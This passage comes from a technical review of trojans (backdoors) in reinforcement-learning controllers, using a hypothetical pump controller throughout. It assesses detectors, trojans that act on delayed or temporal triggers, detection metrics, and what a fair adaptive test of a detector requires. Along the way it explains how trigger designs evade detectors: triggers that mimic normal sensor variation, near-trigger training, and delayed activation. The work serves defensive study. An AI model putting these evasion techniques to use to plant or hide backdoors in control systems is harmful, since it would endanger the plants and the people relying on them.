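The proof also assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions and that the trojaned policy acts optimally in every state that occurs in clean operation. An in-distribution trigger can violate both assumptions. Tank level, water temperature and vibration all vary in normal operation, so the projection would keep all three and the pump trojan would still work.

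The experiments used triggers that satisfied the assumptions. In the Atari game Boxing, the policy read 32 numbers from the game's memory. The trigger set one of them, which is always 0 in normal play, to 255, so a simple range check would have stopped it. In Breakout, the trigger was a square in an unused part of the screen. The projection restored the policy's normal score in both games, using about two dozen clean samples in Boxing and tens of thousands in Breakout.

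This defence failed against the missing tile in tests by Vyas and colleagues. They varied the number of directions kept, up to 28,000, and found no setting that clearly removed the trigger. The missing tile is small, but it lies among pixels that change constantly as the ball breaks the bricks. Whether the projection removes a trigger therefore depends less on how many inputs the trigger changes than on whether those inputs normally vary in the same way.

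Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, also defeated the projection on Atari games, using a trigger they optimised for the attack instead of choosing by hand. They report that Neural Cleanse could not locate the trigger, but they give no detection rates. They attribute the projection's failure to the trigger's small size, but this explanation is incomplete because the projection removes even a tiny trigger if it lies in the discarded directions.

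### Triggers that look like ordinary variation

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi et al., 2026) tested the projection on sensor-like data. The controller manages a mobile network and chooses between two actions. Its 160 inputs are eight measurements, such as data rates, error rates and signal strength, from each of the latest 20 steps. The defence keeps 20 directions. It also works as a detector by measuring how much of each set of inputs the projection removes.

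The first tests used triggers confined to the discarded directions. Against four attack methods, the projection restored all of the lost return, and the detector had an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00. These results mostly confirm the geometry, because the projection removes such triggers entirely.

They then used the full triggers, which imitate a deteriorating connection in which data rates fall and error rates rise. The table shows how much of each trigger's length lay in the discarded directions, and how much of the lost return two defences restored. The autoencoder is a network that compresses the 160 inputs to 24 numbers and rebuilds the inputs from those. It learns only from normal data, but unlike the projection, it can represent curved relationships between the inputs.

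| Attack method | Trigger in discarded directions | Return restored by projection | Return restored by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Inception | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

The projection failed against the last three, and its detector did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.52 and 0.53. For TrojDRL, the triggered inputs looked more normal than clean ones. Uddin and colleagues describe the BadRL trigger as a sparse patch. Changing a few of 160 closely related inputs breaks the usual correlations, whereas a change spread over whole channels can look like an ordinary period of bad reception. These results come closest to measuring a drop in detection as triggers widen, but the attacker also trained the four policies differently, so width may not be the only cause.

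The autoencoder's results suggest that the problem was the use of linear relationships, not joint checking itself. Pumps also have nonlinear relationships, such as the one between flow and pressure. But a defence that reconstructs the sensor readings could hide a pump's real deterioration from the controller.

Uddin and colleagues also trained a small classifier on features such as ratios between channels and whether the measurements were physically consistent. It separated clean from triggered inputs perfectly for all four attacks. However, they trained it on labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a buyer would not have.

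The data used to find the directions must be free of triggers. When 10% of it contained the BadRL trigger, the share of return restored fell from 99.9% to 0%, because the program had learned to treat the trigger as normal variation. The roughly twenty triggered seconds in a month of pump logs are a far smaller share, but a defender who calibrates on a short recording that happens to include the trigger could come closer to 10%.

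### Detection rates by trigger width

Guo and Huang varied trigger width directly, but only in Atari games. They tested PolicyGuard on square patches from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, with three trojaned models for each game and size, and report that it worked consistently well across all of them. These results are weak evidence about sensor triggers, because the patches cover only 0.1% to 0.5% of the 84 × 84 screens that Atari agents usually see, while the pump trojan involves 30% of the readings. A larger patch is also more conspicuous, whereas adding a band on another sensor makes the trigger rarer without making any single reading more unusual.

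The earlier tests with continuous actions do not fill this gap. Each used one kind of trigger, and their results cannot be compared because the tasks, policies and detectors all differ.

No published study appears to have measured how detection changes with the number of sensors in the trigger in a fixed continuous controller. Such a test would have to separate the effect of the number of sensors from that of the trigger's rarity. For the pump, an experimenter could plant triggers over two, five and ten readings, with bands covering 0.3%, 10% and 31% of each reading's range, respectively. All three would occur by chance about as often as the original trigger, so any difference in detection would come from the number of sensors and the width of their bands.

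## Triggers spread over time and recurrent policies

If a controller has memory, its trigger can be a sequence of readings. The readings at each step may be normal, with only their order and timing being unusual.

### How a recurrent policy remembers

A recurrent policy carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. At step t it combines the new readings xₜ with the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ and computes the action from the result:

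hₜ = F(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

aₜ = G(hₜ)

Engineers use such policies when one set of readings doesn't contain enough information. A pump controller might use its memory to estimate how quickly the inflow has been rising, for example. The two usual designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU). Each memory cell c in an LSTM follows the rule

cₜ = f·cₜ₋₁ + i·g

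where g is new content, and the gates f and i, both between 0 and 1, set how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. If f stays at 0.9 and nothing new comes in, 35% of the content is left after 10 steps and 0.2% after 60. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its value indefinitely.

Suppose the pump controller has such a memory, and the vibration reading normally exceeds 0.8 in 2% of seconds. A trojan activates when the reading exceeds 0.8 in the first, fourth and ninth seconds of a nine-second stretch and in none of the seconds between. Someone could activate it by tapping the pump's casing in those three seconds. Tapping in the first, sixth and ninth seconds would not activate it, even though the nine sets of readings could be the same ones in a different order. If the readings were independent from one second to the next, the trigger would occur by chance about once every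 39 hours.

Memory also lets the target behaviour continue after the trigger has gone. The falling level soon switches off the original pump trojan, but the tap trojan could set a memory cell and hold the valve fully open for 90 seconds, which would take the level from 0.5 to −0.4, past the lower limit of −0.375. The tap trojan could also wait an hour before opening the valve.

When a trigger can be spread over T steps, a defender has to search over d × T numbers instead of d, where d is the number of readings per step. Ten readings taken once a second for a minute make 600 numbers. If each reading can take 20 values, there are about 10 trillion combinations for one step and 10²⁶ for two. Most of the two-step combinations are physically impossible, since a tank can't empty in a second, but the number of possible sequences still grows exponentially with T.

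### Early trojans in policies with memory

In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM agent to cross a grid full of holes while seeing only the squares next to it. The trigger was a coloured patch that came into view for a single step. From then on, the agent headed for the attacker's destination instead of the user's. On a 17 × 17 grid, the trojaned agent reached the user's destination in 94.8% of runs without the trigger, against 96.3% for a clean agent. With the trigger, it reached the attacker's destination in 93.4% of runs.

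Yang and colleagues then compared the agents' memories with and without the trigger. When the trigger appeared, some values in the clean agent's memory jumped but soon returned to normal, while some in the trojaned agent's memory stayed outside their normal range long afterwards. When the researchers overwrote some of these values by hand, the agent changed its destination but still avoided the holes. They suspect that an LSTM stores this kind of long-term information in very few cells.

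Ordinary sequences could also activate the trojan. On an empty 23 × 23 grid, the agent went to the attacker's destination although the patch never appeared, and the value of a memory cell that tracked the destination jumped at about step 24. All 1,000 test runs on that grid were identical, so they count as a single case. However, most of the observed accidental activations occurred on grids very different from the training grid. A buyer may therefore learn more from testing a recurrent controller under unfamiliar conditions than from repeating tests under familiar ones.

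*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on an LSTM that assigns computing jobs to ten machines. The triggers are conditions on how much the readings change over four to six steps, so no single step reveals them. Once triggered, the trojan schedules jobs badly for a preset period, which was three to seven steps in the main tests. On average, 97.5% of triggers worked, and the scheduler kept 97.8% of its normal performance. Yu, Liu and colleagues limited both trigger and effect to ten steps because longer memories need larger networks and more training, although one test extended the effect to 42 steps.

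A change between readings can be unusual even when each reading is normal. The triggers appear to be in the job sizes, which vary with a standard deviation of 20 million instructions. Three of the four triggers require two nearby jobs to differ by at least 80 million instructions, which happens in about one in 200 ordinary pairs. A monitor could check for such jumps, but at ten jobs a second it would raise a false alarm about every 20 seconds.

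Neither study tested a detector, and both used discrete actions. The closest examples with continuous actions are the *BACKDOORL* agents, which are also LSTMs and output harmful joint commands after an opponent makes a particular sequence of moves.

### The Colorful Memory trojan

In TrojAI's Colorful Memory task, even a clean agent needs memory, because it has to choose whichever of the two objects at the end of the corridor matches the one in its starting room. The trojaned agent chooses the other object if the wall colours match the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues used policies with gated recurrent units and three kinds of trigger: nine squares at the end of the corridor, three squares in the starting room, or both. Reese and colleagues point out that the pattern is out of view by the time the agent approaches either object, so the agent has to remember it. The actions are discrete, so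 any conclusion about valves drawn from this task is an inference.

Ashcraft and colleagues selected the 24 trojaned agents with perfect scores. Of all 360 attempts to train a trojaned agent, 242 reached a 95% attack success rate, and 310 reached 95% on the normal task. The memory task was probably the main difficulty, since only 90 of 180 clean agents reached 95%.

To reduce accidental activation, the agents trained on near-triggers in ten copies of the task at once. Two copies contained the trigger, four had random colours, and four contained the trigger with a few squares changed, where the agent earned its reward for normal behaviour. Only 45 colourings differ from a nine-square trigger in one square, and 900 differ in two, so training can cover the closest near-triggers thoroughly.

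This removes the leakage that many detectors depend on. If an agent also responded to triggers with one or two wrong squares, 946 colourings would activate the trojan, and a defender would need about 32,000 random colourings for a 95% chance of finding one. If the agent responds only to the exact trigger, the defender needs about 30 million for the same chance. A guided search does no better, because a colouring with eight correct squares produces the same behaviour as one with none.

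Near-trigger training also makes trigger inversion less effective. Reese and colleagues describe a similar technique in WaNet, an attack on image classifiers that also trains the network to give correct answers for distorted triggers. Neural Cleanse then recovered larger triggers, which were harder to flag as outliers. Near-trigger training would be harder with continuous readings. Ten readings over nine seconds make 90 numbers, each of which can be slightly off, so training could cover only a sample of the near-copies, and some leakage would probably remain.

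Detectors still did well on the Colorful Memory networks. Seventeen submissions from five TrojAI teams averaged an AUROC of 0.947 on 48 networks. Eight submissions averaged 0.950 on 80 networks for the continuous navigation robot, which had no memory. Both averages exclude submissions that missed a performance threshold, but the comparison provides no evidence that memory alone hides a trojan from this kind of detector.

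Reese and colleagues also conclude that a higher attack success rate made detection less accurate. Detectors were right 84.6% of the time on the 24 networks with a 100% rate and 89.5% of the time on the other 24. But every selected trojaned network had a 100% rate, while clean networks chose the wrong object in only 2% to 5% of runs with the trigger. The two groups therefore seem to be the trojaned networks and the clean ones. If so, the detectors missed about 15% of trojaned networks and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean ones.

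Accuracy also differed in a way that may be more important: it was 92% on networks with a trigger pattern at the end of the corridor, but 77% on the 16 networks without one. Given how the set was built, these 16 should be the eight trojaned networks whose only trigger was in the starting room and eight clean counterparts. An agent has to remember the starting-room trigger for the whole length of the corridor, so this is some evidence that a longer gap between trigger and action makes detection harder. But the starting-room trigger also has fewer squares, and 16 networks are too few to separate the two effects.

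### What each kind of detector can see

The table applies the main methods to the tap trojan, in a version that waits an hour before it opens the valve.

| Method | The taps | The hour of waiting | The valve opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion on one set of readings | No | No | No |
| Search over sequences | Only if it varies the vibration every second | No | Only if the runs last over an hour |
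| Monitor of the last 20 seconds of readings | Possibly | No | Only if it also checks commands |
| Monitor of the policy residual | No | No | Yes |
| Monitor of the hidden state | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Ordinary inversion changes the readings at one step and checks the action at that step, so it would miss a trigger spread over several steps. It would also miss the trojan of Yang and colleagues if the patch changed only the agent's later moves. A defender could let the optimiser choose the policy's hidden state as well, and it would soon find one that opens the valve. But a clean controller may also have hidden states that open the valve and that no real sequence of readings produces, so the defender would still have to find a sequence that produces the chosen state. SHINE averages the readings from suspicious steps, which discards their order.

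An optimiser can also adjust the whole sequence at once, using each early reading's effect on the later action. The gate multiplies this effect by f at every step. If f is 0.9, only 0.2% of the effect is left after 60 steps, so the optimiser gets little information about how to change the early readings.

Searching simulated runs works better, provided the program varies the vibration within each run, because a constant vibration never produces the taps. If the program draws a new vibration reading every second, uniformly from −1 to 1, the pattern appears about once in 1,900 seconds, so ten runs of ten minutes would probably reveal a trojan that acts as soon as the pattern appears. Finding a pattern of six taps in 30 seconds would take about 63,000 runs.

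*Plan2Cleanse* assumes that the policy does not depend explicitly on earlier steps, so its tree search can start from any state of the plant. With a recurrent controller, the starting state must also include the hidden state. If the vendor's interface can't save and restore the hidden state, every attempt has to replay the run from the beginning. At one step per second, a 10-step search that starts five minutes into a pump run would then take 310 steps per attempt. The search succeeded against the *BACKDOORL* agents, which start to fail soon after the trigger, but with a depth of 10 or 60 steps it would miss a trojan whose effect appears later than that.

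Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard with triggers of 5 to 20 steps in two of the continuous-action games, Run-To-Goal-Ants and You-Shall-Not-Pass. The AUROC stayed above 0.85 at every length, although their main test gave a lower value for the ant game. Detection did not clearly worsen as triggers grew longer. This is expected, because the monitor scores the steps after activation, and the harmful actions need not change with trigger length. The test covered only the first four steps after activation, so it does not show how well the monitor would detect a trojan whose harmful actions start later.

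A CUSUM on the policy residual would raise an alarm when the harmful command opened the valve, however long ago the taps occurred. But the delay makes the cause harder to find, as Yang and colleagues point out. An engineer who examined the last minute of readings before the alarm would find nothing unusual.

Only a monitor of the hidden state could raise an alarm during the wait. The defender could record each memory cell's normal range in clean runs, as Vyas and colleagues did for ordinary activations, and flag any cell that stays outside its range for too long. Yang and colleagues proposed such a monitor but did not test it. They expect some clean agents to need lasting changes in memory as well, for example to complete a long U-turn. A clean pump controller might also keep a record in memory for hours that a filter is clogged, and the monitor would flag it.

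### Clearing the memory

The simplest defence is to reset the hidden state at regular intervals. If the pump's operator resets it every 30 seconds, the tap trojan can hold the valve open for at most 30 seconds, and the level falls only from 0.5 to 0.2. The resets would also interrupt about a quarter of tap patterns, causing them to fail. But a controller that needs a minute of readings to estimate the inflow would never have enough. If the resets came every ten minutes, the controller would have a full minute of history 90% of the time, but the resets would cut short only 15% of the trojan's 90-second openings.

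In Colorful Memory, a reset in the corridor would erase the agent's memory of both the trigger and the object it has to find, so the agent would have to guess. Resetting only the cells that hold the trojan would harm performance much less. Yang and colleagues overwrote some cells and the agent still avoided the holes, which suggests that this is possible. However, they identified the cells by comparing runs with and without the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

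Another option leaves the working controller's memory alone. Every second, the defender replays the last 30 seconds of readings through a copy of the controller that starts with an empty memory, and compares the two valve positions. A large difference means something older than 30 seconds is affecting the command. If the tap trojan waits an hour before acting, the positions differ as soon as the valve opens. If it acts at once, they differ only after about 22 seconds, when the first tap drops out of the replay. This check needs no reference controller, but it also flags any legitimate use of older readings, such as for the clogged filter.

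After an alarm, the defender can look for the cause by replaying the full history repeatedly, each time replacing a different second with typical readings. Replacing any of the three taps returns the valve to normal, while replacing most other seconds changes little. For an hour of logs, this takes 3,600 replays of 3,600 steps each, or about 13 million evaluations of the network, which is quick for a small controller. The replays show only how the network responds to the recorded readings, so the defender needs a simulator to find out what the plant would have done.

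The buyer can avoid hidden states by asking for a controller that receives the last 20 seconds of readings as 200 separate inputs. Such a controller can still recognise the taps, but the whole pattern stays among its inputs for only 12 seconds. The valve would then be open for 12 seconds, which lowers the level from 0.5 to 0.38. However, the controller can't use any reading older than 20 seconds.

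An attacker could still use the plant itself as memory. The trojan could also keep the valve open whenever the level was below 0.4. The first 12 seconds would bring the level into that range, and the low level would then keep the trojan active. But this trojan would respond to a low level without any taps, so a test that started with the tank at 0.3 would expose it.

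## How detection rates are measured and where they mislead

Papers on trojan detection report percentages of different things. TrojAI's teams gave a verdict on each policy, Yu and colleagues on each run (also called an episode), and Guo and Huang on each time step. Chen and colleagues counted random seeds. A rate in one of these units is a poor guide to the rate in another.

The choice of unit matters most for false alarms. When Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard against the Q-Inception attack, it caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but wrongly flagged about 10% of clean steps. For a controller that makes one decision a second, that is about 360 false alarms an hour. If a buyer instead tested each policy once before installing it, a 10% false alarm rate would mean about one clean policy in ten was wrongly flagged, which an engineer could investigate by hand.

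Recall, the share of trojaned cases that a detector flags, changes in the opposite direction. If its errors were independent, a monitor that catches 75% of triggered steps would miss all four seconds of the original pump trojan only 0.4% of the time. The operator could therefore wait for three flagged steps in a row, which would cut false alarms to about three an hour but catch the four-second opening only 53% of the time. The rule would probably remove fewer false alarms than this, because neighbouring steps resemble one another and a monitor that wrongly flags one second will often flag the next.

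PolicyGuard's main test was too small to show whether a monitor's false alarm rate is low enough for use in a plant. It used 10,000 steps, about half of them from clean policies. Even if none of those roughly 5,000 clean steps had caused an alarm, the 3/N rule would only put the false positive rate below 0.06%, which at one step per second allows up to 52 false alarms a day.

### Scores, thresholds and probabilities

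Most detectors produce a score, which the defender turns into a verdict by choosing a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUROC needs no threshold, because it depends only on how the detector ranks trojaned cases against clean ones, with a tie counting as half.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Suppose detector A scores 80% of trojaned policies above every clean one and scatters the other 20% at random among the clean ones. Detector B scores every trojaned policy above 80% of the clean ones but mixes them at random with the remaining 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. At a threshold that flags 1% of clean policies, A catches 80% of the trojaned policies and B catches 5%. A buyer should ask for recall at a low false positive rate, which Yu and colleagues reported for their monitor.

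Cross-entropy evaluates detectors that output a probability p that a policy is trojaned. The loss is −ln p for each trojaned policy and −ln(1 − p) for each clean one, and the score is the average loss, so lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.693. For a clean policy, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3 and an output of 0.999 gives a loss of 6.9, although both lead to the same wrong verdict. Cross-entropy therefore also depends on calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

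TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. Reese and colleagues found that the early detectors were often right at a threshold of 0.5 but had badly calibrated probabilities, which the teams spent a lot of time adjusting. In Round 11, one team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its AUROC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. The programme later made AUROC its main measure.

Round 12, on networks that recognise malicious PDF files, shows how far the two measures can disagree. One team made both of these submissions:

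| Submission | Probabilities it reported | Cross-entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 8 | Only 0 and 0.92 | 0.147 (best in the round) | 0.958 |
| Number 10 | Many different values | 0.244 | 0.992 (best in the round) |

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) calls cross-entropy strictly the more difficult measure. It is more demanding in that a perfect ordering of the networks does not guarantee a good score. But here the submission with the better cross-entropy separated the networks less well.

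The round had 120 test networks. If half were trojaned, submission 8's two scores match those of a detector that flags all 60 trojaned networks and 5 of the 60 clean ones. Its false positive rate would be 8%, and a buyer could not lower it without losing every detection, because the detector outputs only two distinct values. Submission 10 lets the buyer choose a stricter threshold, so it would probably be more useful for inspecting mostly clean policies.

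### Blind tests on withheld networks

TrojAI is the most careful evaluation of trojan detectors so far. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained the networks for each round and divided them into three sets. Teams received the training set, with labels, and submitted their detectors as packaged software. NIST ran the detectors on a hidden test set, on machines cut off from the internet, so no one could help a detector by looking at the networks' behaviour. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and saw their score each time, so they could have improved by trial and error alone. The organisers kept the third set, the holdout set, to check for this.

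Reese and colleagues analysed three rounds with reinforcement-learning agents:

| Round | Actions | Networks | Submissions | Average cross-entropy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised lava grid (August 2023) | Discrete | 296 | 19 | 0.300 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory (September 2024) | Discrete | 48 | 17 | 0.391 | 0.947 |
| Navigation robot (October 2024) | Continuous | 80 | 8 | 0.294 | 0.950 |

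A submission counted towards these averages only if its cross-entropy was below 0.5, its AUROC was at least 0.85, and it could process more than half of the networks. The table's averages therefore describe only the successful detectors and don't indicate how well a detector picked at random would do.

The only continuous-control round uses a navigation robot, with a trojan that responds to the positions of two moving blocks. Three teams had one qualifying submission each, with AUROCs of 0.999, 0.983 and 0.960, and a fourth had five, which averaged 0.932. If the 80 networks were evenly split between trojaned and clean, they formed 1,600 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. An AUROC of 0.999 then means that the best detector rated the clean network as more likely to be trojaned in one or two of those pairs. These results are the strongest published evidence that a detector can recognise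 trojaned networks with continuous actions.

At a threshold of 0.5, the eight submissions were right in 89.5% of their verdicts overall, 94.7% on the shallower networks and 84.4% on the deeper ones. They also did worse on networks with narrower layers and on those that succeeded more often at their task. Reese and colleagues give margins of error of 2.5 and 4.0 percentage points for the two depths. Those margins are what 320 independent verdicts per depth would give, but the verdicts came from eight detectors judging the same 40 networks at each depth. If the detectors had all agreed on every network, the margins would be 7 and 11 points, and the difference between depths could be due to chance.

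The teams also had help that few buyers would have. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), the public training set for this round, contains 80 networks for the same robot. The organisers trained them in the same way as the test networks, with the same kind of trojan.

### Overfitting and transfer

A detector overfits when it learns peculiarities of the networks it was developed on. In Round 4, which used image classifiers, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public training networks and poorly on the test and holdout networks. Its next submission did worse on the training networks but better on the other two sets. In the submissions they examined, Reese and colleagues found no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the hidden test set.

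Combining detectors made overfitting worse. The researchers used the test networks to train programs that merged the outputs of several detectors, then tried these programs on the holdout networks. In a round on question-answering networks, one such program's cross-entropy rose from 0.334 to 0.701, slightly worse than always answering 0.5. The detector that did best on the test set also got worse, going from 0.307 to 0.436. Choosing the best of many detectors by their scores on one set inflates its score on that set, even without any retraining.

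When researchers tested detectors from three of the competition's image-classification rounds on networks from the other two, several that had done well in their own round did poorly. One team's later detectors transferred better, so experience with more kinds of network seems to help. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores describe performance only on the specific dataset and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

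The experiment did not include control policies. Acharya and colleagues moved a detector from one lava grid to another without retuning it, but those two grids are far more alike than a pump and the navigation robot.

### When trojans are rare

About half of TrojAI's networks were trojaned, and most other studies use similar numbers of trojaned and clean cases. The share of alarms that are correct depends on this proportion, but recall and the false positive rate do not.

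Suppose 1% of the policies on the market are trojaned, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 policies, 10 are trojaned, and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. In a test set that was half trojaned, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms on the market to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

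An alarm from such a detector justifies investigating the policy but not accusing the vendor. The absence of an alarm is more informative. Only one of the 892 policies that pass is trojaned, so passing lowers the probability of a trojan from 1% to about 0.1%.

Counting only policies flagged by two detectors would raise the share of correct alarms from 8% to 45% if the second detector had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent. In practice, detectors tend to agree. In TrojAI's first nine competitive rounds, the average correlation between two detectors' outputs was between 0.68 and 0.87. Some of that agreement comes from both being right, but detectors that work in similar ways may well misclassify the same policies.

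### How little a small test proves

Researchers often test a detector on only a few control policies, because each one takes a long time to train. In the *BAFFLE* experiments, Neural Cleanse detected none of the nine trojaned Hopper agents. If its true detection rate were 28%, the chance of nine misses would be 0.72⁹, or about 5%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. Across all four tasks, the method detected two of 36 agents, which lowers the limit to about 16%, but pooling the tasks assumes that the detection rate is the same for a walking robot as for a car.

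The same arithmetic applies to clean policies. In one of the larger tests on simulated bodies, *PolicyCleanse* raised no false alarms on 50 clean agents per game. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 5.8%. If 1% of policies were trojaned and the detector caught all of them, 85% of its alarms would still be false at that rate.

Small tests are especially unreliable when researchers try many settings and report the best. A detector that guesses at random has a 2% chance of classifying at least 15 of 20 policies correctly. If a researcher tries 50 useless settings whose errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one does this well. Real settings usually resemble one another, which reduces the effect. Vyas and colleagues chose the best of 720 combinations of settings, so their detection rate may be somewhat too high. Researchers can avoid this problem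 by setting the threshold on clean data alone, or by tuning it on one family of attacks and reporting results on another.

### Test sets that favour the detector

A detector may learn to recognise how a laboratory trains its networks instead of what a trojan does. In an early language-model round, TrojAI's organisers used fixed phrases as triggers, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The trojaned models had seen these phrases so often in training that they completed them from the first word. This made the trojans very easy to detect, so the organisers had to change their method. In an image round and a text round, the organisers used adversarial training to help the networks train, and its settings also seemed to affect the detectors' confidence, although nobody had intended to link them to the trojans.

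Training the clean and trojaned policies with the same recipe keeps the detector from succeeding just by telling two recipes apart, a possible flaw in the tests of *PolicyCleanse*. But it also makes the clean policies more alike than policies from different vendors. A better test would use several recipes and train both clean and trojaned policies with each.

Many tests also use triggers designed for images, such as the square patches in Guo and Huang's Atari experiments. TrojAI's organisers deliberately moved away from patches for their agents, but their first lava round was still easy because its trigger produced observations that never occur in the environment. The trigger multiplied every number in the agent's observation by one constant and added another. One weight-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 on these networks. A check on the incoming observations might have stopped the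 attack without inspecting the network.

The trojans used in tests also tend to work nearly every time. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, the programme's manager, Kristopher Reese, estimates attack success rates of 90% to 95% for some of the test models. An attacker who can repeat the trigger may accept a much lower rate. If the trojan responded to one trigger in ten, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Chen and colleagues' experiments on a mobile network showed that such rare responses can make a trojan much harder to find.

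### Natural trojans

Natural trojans are triggers that nobody planted. They can come from gaps in the training data or from shortcuts the network learned. An attacker who discovers one can use it like a planted trigger.

Suppose an honest vendor trains the pump controller in a simulator where warm water and strong vibration never occur together. Training then does nothing to correct how the controller behaves when they do, and it might open the valve fully. The network could be identical to one with a planted trojan. A detector that sees only the network cannot tell the two apart, because they differ only in how they were made.

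To keep natural weaknesses out of the test, TrojAI's organisers made their networks as accurate as possible and as robust to adversarial examples as was reasonable, and set aside those that missed the accuracy criteria for release. The teams still had to add filters to remove false alarms, which were often ordinary classification errors. Such careful training and selection is sensible in an experiment on planted trojans, but it makes the clean networks more accurate and robust than many that a buyer will meet. The false positive rate on vendors' policies could therefore be considerably higher.

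Tests usually count the discovery of a natural trojan as a false positive, though it may be useful to a buyer. In the example with 108 alarms, if 30 of the 99 flagged clean policies had a natural trigger that opened the valve dangerously, 39 of the alarms, or 36%, would have revealed a real fault. A study should therefore report both how often the detector finds a reproducible fault and how often it correctly identifies a planted one.

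This is only possible if the detector returns a trigger that the buyer can replay in a simulator, which weight analysis does not.

### What a fair adaptive test requires

A detector's results on existing attacks are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences against trojans, found that most studies relied on weak attackers, simple datasets and fixed triggers, and often left out adaptive attacks. Selected defences performed substantially worse when *SoK* retested them on harder datasets and against adaptive, stealthy attacks. It recommends that every evaluation include at least difficult data, a variety of attacks and an attacker who adapts to the defence.

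For a control policy, a fair adaptive test would need to meet these conditions:

- The attacker knows the detector and its threshold, and can run a copy of it.
- The attacker trains the trojan to lower the detector's score and tries several ways of doing so, such as smaller errors, slower harm, rarer responses and a coded branch.
- The study measures the harm to the plant and the policy's normal performance, because a trojan that escapes detection by doing nothing is no threat.
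- The defender sets the threshold on clean data before the attack, and the study reports the false positive rate at that threshold.
- The attacker trains enough separate policies to give a meaningful detection rate.

TrojAI did not meet the first two conditions. The trojans in each round stayed fixed while the teams submitted successive detectors, so only the defenders could adapt. The organisers did try existing detectors while designing a round on Android malware. The best one had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the attacks, so measured performance can depend heavily on the choice of attack.

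The adaptive test in *PolicyCleanse* comes closer, but it tested only Trojans that make the agent fail more slowly, on one agent per game. Guo and Huang also tried only one way of disguising the actions, and they refitted the monitor after the attack, which a real defender could not count on being able to do.

Urbina and colleagues ran the most demanding published test, though they were not studying trojans. They gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector, and reported how much damage the attacks did undetected and the time between false alarms. The attacks falsified sensor readings and actuator commands, so the results do not apply directly to a trojaned policy. No published test of a trojan detector for continuous control appears to meet all five conditions.

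Their approach would suit the pump well. An experimenter could set each monitor to give one false alarm a month, train trojans to drain the tank without setting it off, and report the lowest water level any of them caused. Detectors used before installation would need a different threshold, such as one false alarm per 100 clean policies, but the experimenter could measure the harm the same way.
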